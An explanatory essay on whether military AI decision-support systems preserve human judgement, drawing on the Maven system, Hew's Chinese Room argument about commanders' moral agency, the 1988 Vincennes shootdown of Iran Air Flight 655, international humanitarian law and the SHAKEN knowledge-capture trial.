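# Can AI decision support preserve human judgement in combat by capturing knowledge for reuse?

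## What is military AI decision support, and what is it promised to do?

A military AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to help a person make decisions, by analysing information or recommending actions. Armed forces use such software for maintenance, supply, intelligence, planning and choosing targets. Part of its purpose is to store what experienced officers and analysts know and give it to people who must decide quickly, often with less experience and little sleep. Supporters and critics disagree about whether people who rely on this stored knowledge still exercise judgement.

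Suppose a captain is the staff officer on the night shift in a brigade headquarters when a drone crew reports enemy vehicles halted at the edge of a village. The commander wants advice within ten minutes on whether to attack, because the vehicles may move. The captain has to work out what the vehicles are doing, who else is in the village, which weapon could reach them, what other task needs that weapon, and how the enemy would respond. The facts are spread across a dozen reports and video feeds, and the one major who has seen a halt like this before is in another headquarters.

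A system could give the captain a fused picture, which is one map that merges the separate feeds. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops for the US military, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in this way. A system could also warn the captain. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes software that keeps a running summary of the situation and flags changes, such as a new contact or a shift in an enemy unit's readiness. Other possible outputs are a ranking of the available weapons or responses and a draft plan. Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. The captain can catch a misplaced map symbol by looking at the video, but a ranking is based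 on rules or numbers that the captain has probably never seen.

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype for leaders of small units. A leader draws a route on the unit's digital map, and a combat simulator runs the mission against the expected enemy. In a second mode, still under development, AI agents would practise the mission many times in the simulator and return the best plan they found. Corbett allows up to six hours for a result because squads and platoons plan on roughly that timescale. The test scenario sets one squad of about ten soldiers against another in a mock village, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft. A language model can write a plan much faster, but that plan has not been tested in a simulator. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes systems of this kind as proposing and refining plans in real time. It names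 Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that brings AI agents into military planning, as one of the clearest examples.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees (branching sequences of questions) to which developers gradually added specialist knowledge. Machine learning has since shifted much of the work from writing rules to training on data.

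Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the systems by function into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive, though many do more than one of these. The captain's fused map is descriptive, a forecast of where the vehicles will go next is predictive, and the ranking and the draft plan are prescriptive. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also object to the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role when in many cases it appears to weaken it. The objection is fair. The name is now established, but it describes what the systems are intended to do, and evidence is needed to show whether a given system does it.

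Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon's directive on the subject defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The difference between the two types of weapon is who selects the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A decision-support system informs the person who selects the target and does not fire weapons itself.

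The line is less clear in practice, because AI now advises on steps well before anyone aims a weapon. Suppose software proposes a target, an officer approves it in a few seconds, and a guided munition flies to it. Under the Pentagon's wording, the munition is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, however little that person contributed to the choice. Just Security notes that it is unclear where the directive would place systems that plan and recommend multi-step actions. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

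Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which states have debated at the United Nations for more than a decade. In November 2026, a UN conference again ended without a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the focus on weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more.

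Most of the concern about decision support is about targeting, the process of finding, identifying, approving and striking a target, and then assessing the result. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which scored people as possible threats. Both can make the same mistake, but fewer steps separate a mistaken nomination from someone's death. The other recurring term is "course of action", an outline plan for accomplishing a military mission. The captain might offer the commander three: strike the vehicles now, watch them, or block the road and wait for daylight. Staffs usually compare several before the commander picks one.

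### How expertise gets into a machine

Some of what the absent major knows is explicit knowledge, which people can write down, such as the range of a gun, the steps for requesting a strike, or the usual spacing of vehicles in a supply column. Some is tacit knowledge, skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The major might watch the video and feel that the halt is wrong for a supply column, but need an hour to explain why, or never manage to. *AI at War*, an online essay, lists intuition, practical experience and social norms among the sources of knowledge that nobody can codify. That may be too strong, since a model trained on thousands of an expert's decisions can reproduce patterns that the expert never stated. But tacit knowledge is still the main difficulty for knowledge capture, which means recording what experts know in a form that a machine can apply to later cases.

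Captured knowledge takes four forms. The oldest is a set of rules, which a reader can inspect line by line. The rules and a store of facts make up a knowledge base, which the system uses to reason. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes older military systems built this way from doctrine and expert knowledge. One earlier design it reviews split the knowledge into two parts, one for identifying explanations worth considering and one for evaluating them. For the captain's vehicles, the first part might propose refuelling, a breakdown or preparation for an artillery attack, and the second might treat ammunition trucks as evidence for the attack.

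Expertise can also sit in model weights, the numbers that a learning system adjusts during training. Readers can't inspect these in the same way, and the choices behind them can be surprising. The agents in Corbett's prototype, for example, learn from a points table: 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, minus 5 for losing their own, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and minus 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. If the score is the sum of these terms, ignoring some small adjustments for movement, an attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of ten friendly soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, while an attack that never makes contact scores about zero. Few platoon leaders would prefer the first result. These are early values in a research prototype and are easy to change, but a leader who received only the recommended route could not tell that someone had chosen how to weigh friendly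 deaths against enemy deaths.

The third form is a searchable collection of doctrine, past orders and reports on earlier operations. Software finds the passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them, so the user can, at least in principle, read the source. Armies have long stored experience in writing. In *From aye, aye to AI*, the retired Australian air marshal John Harvey compares language models with doctrine, which condenses experience into guidance that others can use in an uncertain future.

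The last form is a profile of a decision-maker, which records how a particular person, or a kind of person, tends to choose. It consists of decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies such as aversion to risk. *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence*, which long predates language models, called for a model of command decisions to include levels of aggressiveness and willingness to take risks. Rules and documents record what experts know about war, but a profile records how someone weighs one bad outcome against another, and two equally expert officers may differ on that.

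### The promise

Supporters usually begin by arguing that AI can speed up decisions. Many use the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the last move. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* calls the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions the most critical capabilities in military operations. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects similar official statements, including a Japanese plan to accelerate decision-making with AI by 2027 and a US strategy under which new technology would let leaders "make better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield".

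The most important argument that decision support could preserve human judgement is that experts are scarce; speed alone would not preserve it. A division has few officers who have planned a river crossing under fire, and they cannot be everywhere. Corbett observes that a small-unit leader plans with little help beyond personal training and that of the troops. If a machine can hold part of what the experts know, every headquarters can consult it at any hour, even after the experts have retired or died.

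Another claim is that software, which does not tire, can catch what tired planners overlook. Probasco and colleagues found proposals to use AI to search a staff's own findings and plans for weaknesses, and they describe REASON, a US intelligence research programme meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. This may be the use that best preserves human judgement, because the person reaches a view before the software is used to test it.

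Supporters also expect software to take over routine work, leaving time for judgement. Terrill reports that the US Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Officials say the wider system processes about six million pages of text a day, more than any staff could read. Commanders will decide whether the hours saved go to thinking or to handling more decisions in the same shift.

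Some governments hope decision support will remove human judgement rather than preserve it. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that looks forward to "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in political and military decisions. On that view, judgement is a source of error. People can therefore praise decision support for opposite reasons, and evidence that a system speeds up decisions does not show whether it preserves judgement or removes it.

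Measurements of the promised relief are also scarce at the small-unit level. Corbett argues that AI could reduce the time and mental effort tactical leaders need for planning, but leaves measuring both to a later study with people. Probasco and colleagues caution that past research found few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

### The worries, and a working definition of judgement

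A system that gives staff more alerts, candidate targets and options than they can properly consider in the time available creates the overload it was supposed to relieve. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task. An officer who has never planned unaided, for example, may fail to notice a bad plan. Users can also trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, while algorithm aversion is rejecting that output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Researchers have done little behavioural work on automation bias among soldiers, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) points out, so arguments about it often rely on evidence from civilian settings.

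The meaningful human judgement at risk is a decision by a person who understands the situation, can check the advice, and has the time and authority to reject it. Official language is looser. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of weapons but doesn't formally define the phrase. According to Just Security, US diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that merely having a person in the process does little to guarantee meaningful judgement, since that person can end up approving the advice without scrutiny.

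*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a front-line leader named Shevchenko who receives a single alert. It says that a suspected armoured column has halted three kilometres to the north and, based on logistical patterns, may be preparing an artillery position. Shevchenko requests a strike without seeing the full feeds or reports, and the target is hit moments later. The article presents this as a model of command "unburdened by data overload". Shevchenko has the authority to hold back, but the scene doesn't show anyone checking what the column is or what it is doing, though the alert is uncertain about both. Perhaps an analyst at headquarters could have checked. If nobody could, the judgement behind the strike request came mostly from the software.

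### How widely armed forces use these systems in 2026

Decision support has spread quickly. A senior Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of the US campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*) that the software has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Every Marine Corps command has been able to obtain accounts since October, but only some 5,500 Marines, a few per cent of the service, used Maven in one month of that summer.

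NATO's version became operational in an initial form in 2026, and all 32 member nations have access to it, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland has signed its own contract. The obstacles to wider use among allies are mainly political or bureaucratic, according to *Coalition Operations*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Habit is also an obstacle. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News that generals and admirals favour the system, but that his own peers in the middle ranks resist it because they would rather stick with PowerPoint.

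## What must commanders understand and be able to check for a decision to be their own?

Meaningful human judgement requires a person who understands the situation and can check the advice, but no commander understands or checks everything. The captain in the brigade headquarters cannot re-read every report behind a symbol on the map. The captain can still make the decision with some of these gaps, but others mean that whoever built the system has made it.

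In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew, a researcher in Australia's defence department, asks how the design of a command system could undermine a commander's moral agency. Having moral agency means being someone who deserves praise or blame for an action.

### The Chinese Room in a command centre

Hew borrows a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese works alone in a closed room with cards that have Chinese characters on them. When more cards arrive through a slot, he looks up their shapes in an English rulebook to find which cards to send back. The rulebook is good enough that people outside receive sensible replies. Searle used the story to attack the claim that running the right program would give a computer a mind, since the man does everything the computer does without understanding the conversation.

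Hew puts a commander in the man's place. The incoming cards become symbols on an electronic map, the output slot becomes a control panel, and the rulebook becomes whatever rules the commander applies, such as setting a flag when a certain symbol enters a circle. Commanders don't consult a literal rulebook, but Hew argues that memorising the rules changes nothing and that following them out of habit is worse. A commander who reacts only to the shapes and positions of symbols processes them syntactically, without regard to what they stand for.

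Hew accepts Searle's conclusion that a pure rule-follower, considered as a computer, has no mind, and he holds that moral agency requires more than a mind. So a commander who only matches symbols to rules is not a moral agent in that task. Hew adds that anyone who disagrees would have to grant moral agency to thermostats and mousetraps. He therefore requires commanders to think about what their information means. The captain has to think about trucks, drivers and villagers as well as the red diamond inside the ring.

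Hew also requires that commanders be able to check whether the symbols are true. He admits that this does not follow directly from the Chinese Room, because here the commander can read the display and only lacks a way to test it. The need arises from how command systems gather information. A video camera extends human eyesight, so the commander sees roughly what a person there would see. A radar runs its measurements through an algorithm to infer that an object exists, and the map shows that inference. A commander who works from such inferences must be able to establish that the sensor works and that it has a record of giving correct results when used as it is now, for instance in this weather. Commanders must also be able to check that the symbols they send out correspond to what will happen.

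Both requirements have rough parallels in Aristotle, who excused actions done under compulsion or through ignorance. He considered an act compelled when the person contributes nothing to its cause, and the man in the room contributed nothing to the rulebook. Aristotle did not excuse ignorance that a person could have avoided, such as a drunk's. A commander who could have tested a sensor but did not bother is therefore still to blame.

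Hew offers these only as necessary conditions. Failing either is grounds for denying that the commander was a moral agent, but passing both does not prove that the commander was one, and he thinks sufficient conditions are too hard to state for now. An armed force could therefore use his test to reject a system but not to certify one. He also finds no established way of dividing responsibility when a commander's agency fails, though it might pass to the people who designed, authorised or built the system.

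Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion, often by replying that the man, the cards and the rulebook might together understand Chinese. This reply does little to weaken Hew's argument, because a headquarters can collectively understand a situation that its commander does not, and the commander answers for the order. A harder problem for Hew is that the man in the room has a mind. He knows that he is sorting cards, and he could stop. A commander who applies rules by rote likewise knows that the key launches a missile, so it seems premature to conclude that the commander bears no responsibility. Hew's argument works better as a claim about particular judgements, because such a commander decided to follow the system but never decided that this aircraft or these trucks were hostile.

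### When a stored rule is someone else's rulebook

Suppose the brigade's system holds a rule from the absent major that a halted column with ammunition trucks, spread out along a track, is probably preparing an artillery position. The captain's screen shows "artillery preparation, high confidence". If the captain knows only that high confidence normally leads to a strike request, the captain is using the major's knowledge as a rule to follow. The answer may be right, and better than the captain would have reached alone, but it is not the captain's own judgement of the vehicles.

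The same rule could work as doctrine does for an officer who has absorbed it. The captain would know why gunners spread out their vehicles, what else produces the same pattern (a breakdown, a fuel stop, fear of drones), and what would count against the rule's conclusion, such as civilians climbing into the trucks. This knowledge helps in unusual cases, because someone who knows the reason for a rule can tell when the reason no longer applies. It matters little whether the rule comes from a book or from software. Hew's argument also applies to officers who follow printed doctrine by rote, and a rule from software can become the captain's own once the captain has understood and tested it.

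This is easier with rules and documents that the captain can read than with model weights. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* sets out the International Committee of the Red Cross's views on a study it commissioned from the writer Arthur Holland Michel. It contrasts rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with machine learning, where the system can form the assumptions that give its data meaning. A complex system may also merge several analyses that people used to do separately, leaving the user with a single decision about whether to rely on it.

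A confidence score does not provide the missing check. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground robot that reports 95 per cent confidence that the object in front of it is an enemy truck. The score measures how well the object fits the model, so it might be just as high for cardboard wheels that the enemy has set out to fool the sensor, or for another vehicle in fog. To meet Hew's requirement, the captain would need to know whether anyone had tested the model against decoys and in fog, or to have another source without the same weakness, such as a drone crew looking at the trucks.

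The weighting of risk in a decision-maker's profile is neither true nor false, so the captain can only ask whether he or she would defend it.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

Hew tests his argument on the case of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

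Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It flew for seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

About three minutes after the airliner took off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a coded radio reply of a type that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aircraft send such replies in answer to a signal from a ship's equipment. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed near Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. The supervisor reported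 the aircraft as an F-14, and most of the people in the command centre accepted his report.

Hew calls this explanation plausible speculation that officials never confirmed. The U.S. Department of Defense report, however, concludes that the supervisor matched the signal to the wrong aircraft, and leaves open only which aircraft sent it. Hew treats the mistake as an example of syntactic processing. People read two sets of symbols as one object because the symbols appeared side by side on a display, although the aircraft they described were miles apart.

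In his other example, a track number was reused for a different aircraft. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, labelled it 4131. The linked computers then assigned it 4131 on both ships. A British warship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. According to Rogers's memoir, which Hew cites, the captain asked "What is 4474 doing?" as the airliner came within 20 nautical miles. He presumably meant the approaching aircraft. Hew thinks that at least one crew member keyed in 4474 and retrieved data on the friendly aircraft, which was descending and accelerating.

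The official report's finding that a "track crossover problem did not occur" does not rule out Hew's claim. It excludes only the possibility that two aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link, whereas Hew's claim is about a person typing the old number. The recordings show that roughly two minutes before launch, one console operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 nautical miles away. This fits Hew's account but does not prove it, because the investigators did not connect that operator with the false altitude reports that reached the captain.

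Those altitude reports fit the Chinese Room less well. The airliner climbed throughout and was at about 13,000 feet when the missiles were launched. In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information around the command centre, reported that it was descending. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. The investigators, drawing on navy medical advisers, suspected "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to match.

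He had a vivid but wrong idea of what the symbols meant. Hew recommends systems that help people to form a plausible story about what they see and to reject symbols that no story explains. On the Vincennes, an attack was a plausible story because intelligence had warned of attacks over the holiday weekend and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Thinking about what symbols mean protects against error only if people also look for facts that would contradict their story.

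### Did the crew reject a correct answer?

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin use the same event to illustrate algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, which mainly reports an experiment with West Point cadets, they write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. This is partly right. Aegis had data showing the airliner's correct altitude and its real identification code, which was of a kind that civilian aircraft generally use. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

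The crew neglected correct readings, but they did not overrule a correct recommendation, because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to judge that themselves, and the civilian-type code could not settle it because military aircraft can send the same kind.

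The testimony also doesn't suggest that they distrusted the machine. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen the true altitude at a glance on the console in front of him. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable.

A stored rule also played a part. Under task-force guidance, ships were to label all tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator applied the label to Flight 655 as it crossed the coast. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, said afterwards that he would have the guidance corrected. Although people wrote and applied the rule, they classed an airliner as a presumed enemy before anyone had considered what the aircraft was.

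The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe doubted that either the F-14 label or the altitude reports decided the outcome, since the aircraft was unidentified, silent and closing. Crist thought the last altitude report may have been pivotal. The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat because of its path, its lack of detectable radar emissions and past experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a Hajj pilgrimage flight. His problem was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

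The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the secretary of defense promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and that no one in the navy was disciplined. Officials held that the crew's mistakes did not amount to negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility. The case illustrates the difficulty Hew describes in dividing responsibility, since the inquiry found serious errors among the crew and shortcomings in the equipment but no American culpable for the result.

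### Relying on other people's knowledge

Crowe defended the crew by writing that nobody can double-check every report in the heat of battle, so a captain must rely on subordinates. This argument applies to all command. Generals have always depended on other people's knowledge, so that dependence does not destroy a commander's agency.

This does not defeat Hew's account, as it would a theory that required commanders to verify everything personally. Hew requires only that commanders have the means to check, and holds them answerable if they choose not to use those means. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser needed only to look at his console. Rogers could not check as easily, because his own display stayed focused on the gunboats and the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. Time also matters, because a check that takes ten minutes is no use to a commander who has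 four, though Hew does not make time a condition.

Advice from a person does have advantages over a stored rule. The captain can ring the major, describe the village and ask what would change the major's mind. The major may raise a question the captain had not thought of, and shares the blame if the advice is careless. Some software can also answer follow-up questions, but its answers help only if they give the real grounds for the recommendation. However, developers can measure how often software has been right in similar cases, and few people have measured this for majors.

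Relying on captured knowledge can be as legitimate as relying on a colleague, provided the commander knows roughly where it works and where it fails, and has some independent way to catch mistakes. It is a separate question whether officers keep the moral and practical skill to do this after years of relying on AI decision support.

### Deciding in advance

If a fight leaves no time to think, a commander could do some of the thinking beforehand. Devitt proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous systems, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want once they can no longer decide. The directives are meant for machines that act out of contact, or too fast or too slowly for people to usefully follow. The idea is also relevant to decision support, because the commander would write the rulebook.

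Lawyers, engineers and operational experts would first work in simulation, slowing down fast systems so that people could follow each choice and speeding up systems that do almost nothing for hours. The commander would then approve a directive listing the permitted missions and conditions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who answers for which function, and what the system must record. In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and act within the directive's limits. Devitt ties moral responsibility to autonomy, knowledge and capability, so a commander who approved the directive on the basis of partial or slanted information would not count as responsible.

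Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have been of some use, for example with dementia patients, but cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and patients and doctors cannot discuss every combination of illness and treatment. War is at least as hard to predict, and the enemy creates some of the surprises on purpose. She answers that armed forces can restrict a machine to a limited set of functions, and that it will not deviate from what the commander authorised. Yet deviating is sometimes the right response to a surprise. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

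Earlier consent plausibly covers the kinds of variation the commander considered, such as a larger column or a wetter road. It is much weaker for circumstances that nobody imagined. Suppose the brigade commander has directed the system to recommend an immediate strike on any halted column with ammunition trucks, unless its sensors detect civilians nearby. Villagers fleeing the fighting then climb into the trucks, but the sensors register only vehicles. The situation fits the directive's wording but not its purpose. The commander accepted some risk of sensor error and can fairly answer for that. But the commander never considered whether to attack trucks full of refugees, so signing the directive was not a judgement that such an attack would be acceptable.

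With decision support, unlike the systems Devitt had in mind, a person is still present at the time of action. Software could show the captain what the commander decided when there was time to think, and how tonight's situation differs from the rehearsed cases. The captain could then follow the directive or set it aside. The directive would preserve the commander's forethought, but it might also make a junior officer reluctant to depart from it.

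### What the law requires of people

International humanitarian law, the body of rules that limits how wars are fought, requires several judgements before an attack. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The captain's advice must therefore address whether the vehicles are a military objective, how much harm to the village would be excessive, and whether there is time for another drone pass.

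The treaties rarely state that a human must make these judgements. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), legal researcher Anna Greipl identifies Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as one of the few clear references to a human decision-maker, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Where the treaties are silent, legal experts widely assume that a human decides. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. However, the ICRC treats the rules on proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the protocol.

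The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations and cannot transfer them, or the responsibility for them, to a machine. It reasons that the law places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that only people can comply with those duties or answer for breaking them. The judgements also depend on context and values. For example, a sensor cannot measure whether a number of deaths would be excessive.

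The ICRC's position is compatible with the argument that a well-tested model may predict blast damage better than a tired captain. Commanders have a duty to assess information from all available sources, and software may help them do it. The ICRC objects when a technical estimate replaces the legal conclusion, and it thinks that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess. Users must be able to understand, challenge and disregard an output. They should be able to cross-check it against another source, and they need time to deliberate. These demands are close to Hew's, apart from the need for time. The ICRC points out that "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing the tempo, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

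Greipl doubts that safeguards at the moment of decision are enough. She argues that humanitarian law is based on the idea of a perfectly rational person in control of a tool, whereas real users absorb a system's assumptions without noticing. For example, software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from the training data. An officer who already finds the movement suspicious probably won't question the result. The officer still makes the legal judgement, but on facts that the software has already sorted. Greipl would look for human influence across the system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to reviews after use. This approach describes the causes of a wrongful strike more accurately, but it also attributes them to more people, which makes Hew's unsolved problem of dividing responsibility more pressing.

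### Directive 3000.09 and international commitments

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because it is wrongly presumed to preserve human judgement, when it actually shapes the available choices before a person sees them.

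The law of war applies whatever the directive covers, which narrows the gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would amend the directive to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would also require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, readable records of the system's reasoning, and legal reviews of the software as a "means or method of warfare".

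Designating an accountable person would be the easiest of these changes, but on its own it could do harm by blaming an officer who had no real chance to catch the error. Devitt calls soldiers in that position "cooked apples", meaning sane, rational people who have lost control of a decision because the system around them has reduced their role in it. Careful review would help, but it takes time, so commanders would have to accept fewer targets or assign more people to examine them.

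The White House's review has put the directive's definitions in question, but changing the definition of a weapon would not by itself bring advisory software under the directive. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies in June 2026 to speed up their adoption of AI.

A provisional UN text of May 2025 on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" (quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*). The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers military AI more widely. Its signatories agree that people who use such systems, or approve their use, should be trained well enough to understand the systems'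 limits and make informed judgements. The declaration is not legally binding, and a trained officer would still need time and a second source to check a recommendation.

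## How well did systems built from officers' written rules work?

Written rules should be the easiest of the four forms of captured knowledge to check. Around 2000, the US military paid for two research systems that applied such rules to plans for ground battles. SHAKEN critiqued plans that officers had already made, while CADET filled in the details of an officer's outline.

SHAKEN belonged to Rapid Knowledge Formation, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An earlier DARPA programme had produced large knowledge bases that could answer intelligence analysts' questions, including some the analysts had thought unanswerable. However, an ontologist, a specialist in defining concepts formally, had to learn each subject from an expert and then translate it into logic. *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004), the final report of another Rapid Knowledge Formation project, describes this process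 as slow and expensive. DARPA wanted to know whether experts could write the rules themselves.

### How SHAKEN turned drawings into rules

*A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) describes how an officer could use SHAKEN without learning formal logic. The officer drew a graph, with boxes for units, places and actions and labelled lines for the relations between them, and the software derived the logical statements from it. Many of the boxes came from a library of general concepts. For example, the military task "canalize" (restricting an enemy's movement to a narrow zone) was a special case of "confine", so the software could apply what it already held about confining to that task.

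Officers used these graphs to write patterns, which link a feature of a plan to a score for qualities such as risk, simplicity or use of terrain. One pattern credits a plan for keeping some forces in reserve, and another marks a plan down for putting tanks in a city without infantry to protect them. The software searched each plan for matching features, and several hundred built-in transformations helped it find matches that were not word for word. For instance, if a plan put a force in a city, the software could infer that the force's tanks were there too.

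Officers could also add exceptions to general requirements, including one about combat power, a number that represents a unit's fighting strength. SHAKEN calculated combat power from the unit's equipment and subunits, and reduced it as the unit took losses during the plan. For each task, the knowledge base held the ratio of friendly to enemy combat power that officers generally consider sufficient, which is normally 3 for an attack.

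Suppose a plan sends an aviation battalion with a combat power of 6 against an armoured unit with a combat power of 10 (both numbers are invented). The ratio is 0.6, so the software flags the attack as too weak. An expert knows that aircraft don't need to outnumber tanks as other tanks would, so the expert draws a new kind of attack, by an aviation unit on armour, with a required ratio of 0.5. After that, a planner only has to enter "attack". The software identifies the special case from the units involved and accepts the attack because 0.6 is above 0.5. If earlier fighting in the plan had cut the battalion's combat power to 4, the ratio would be 0.4 and the warning would return.

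An officer who doubted the warning could open an explanation of how the software had reached its figures. But the rule contains the expert's conclusion without the reasons for it. It has no condition about air defences, so the software would still accept the attack if the tanks had anti-aircraft missiles beside them. One of the officers who tested SHAKEN also entered a rule that a ratio of 0.3 is sufficient for seizing a bridge. Taken literally, this allows an attack on any bridge by a force less than a third as strong as its defenders. The officer presumably had a particular kind of bridge, or a surprise attack, in mind.

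### The SHAKEN trial

Barker and colleagues tested the system over 15 days with two retired officers, a lieutenant general and an intelligence officer, neither of whom had training in formal logic. The officers spent the first seven days in training. They then entered plans, wrote their own critiques by hand, and added rules that let the software produce a critique. When its critique differed from theirs, they revised the rules. By the end they had entered three plans and 60 pieces of knowledge.

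The officers then scored the software's critiques from −2 to +2 for correctness. One representative plan had 16 relevant qualities. The software scored +2 on eight of them, +1 on three, −1 on four and −2 on one, an average of about 0.8.

This was a lenient test because the officers marked critiques generated from their own rules, which they had already adjusted to match their own handwritten answers. Even so, five of the 16 scores were negative. Barker and colleagues conclude only that an officer could enter at least some of his knowledge with reasonable accuracy. The scores support that, but they don't show how the rules would perform on an unfamiliar plan or whether another officer would agree with them.

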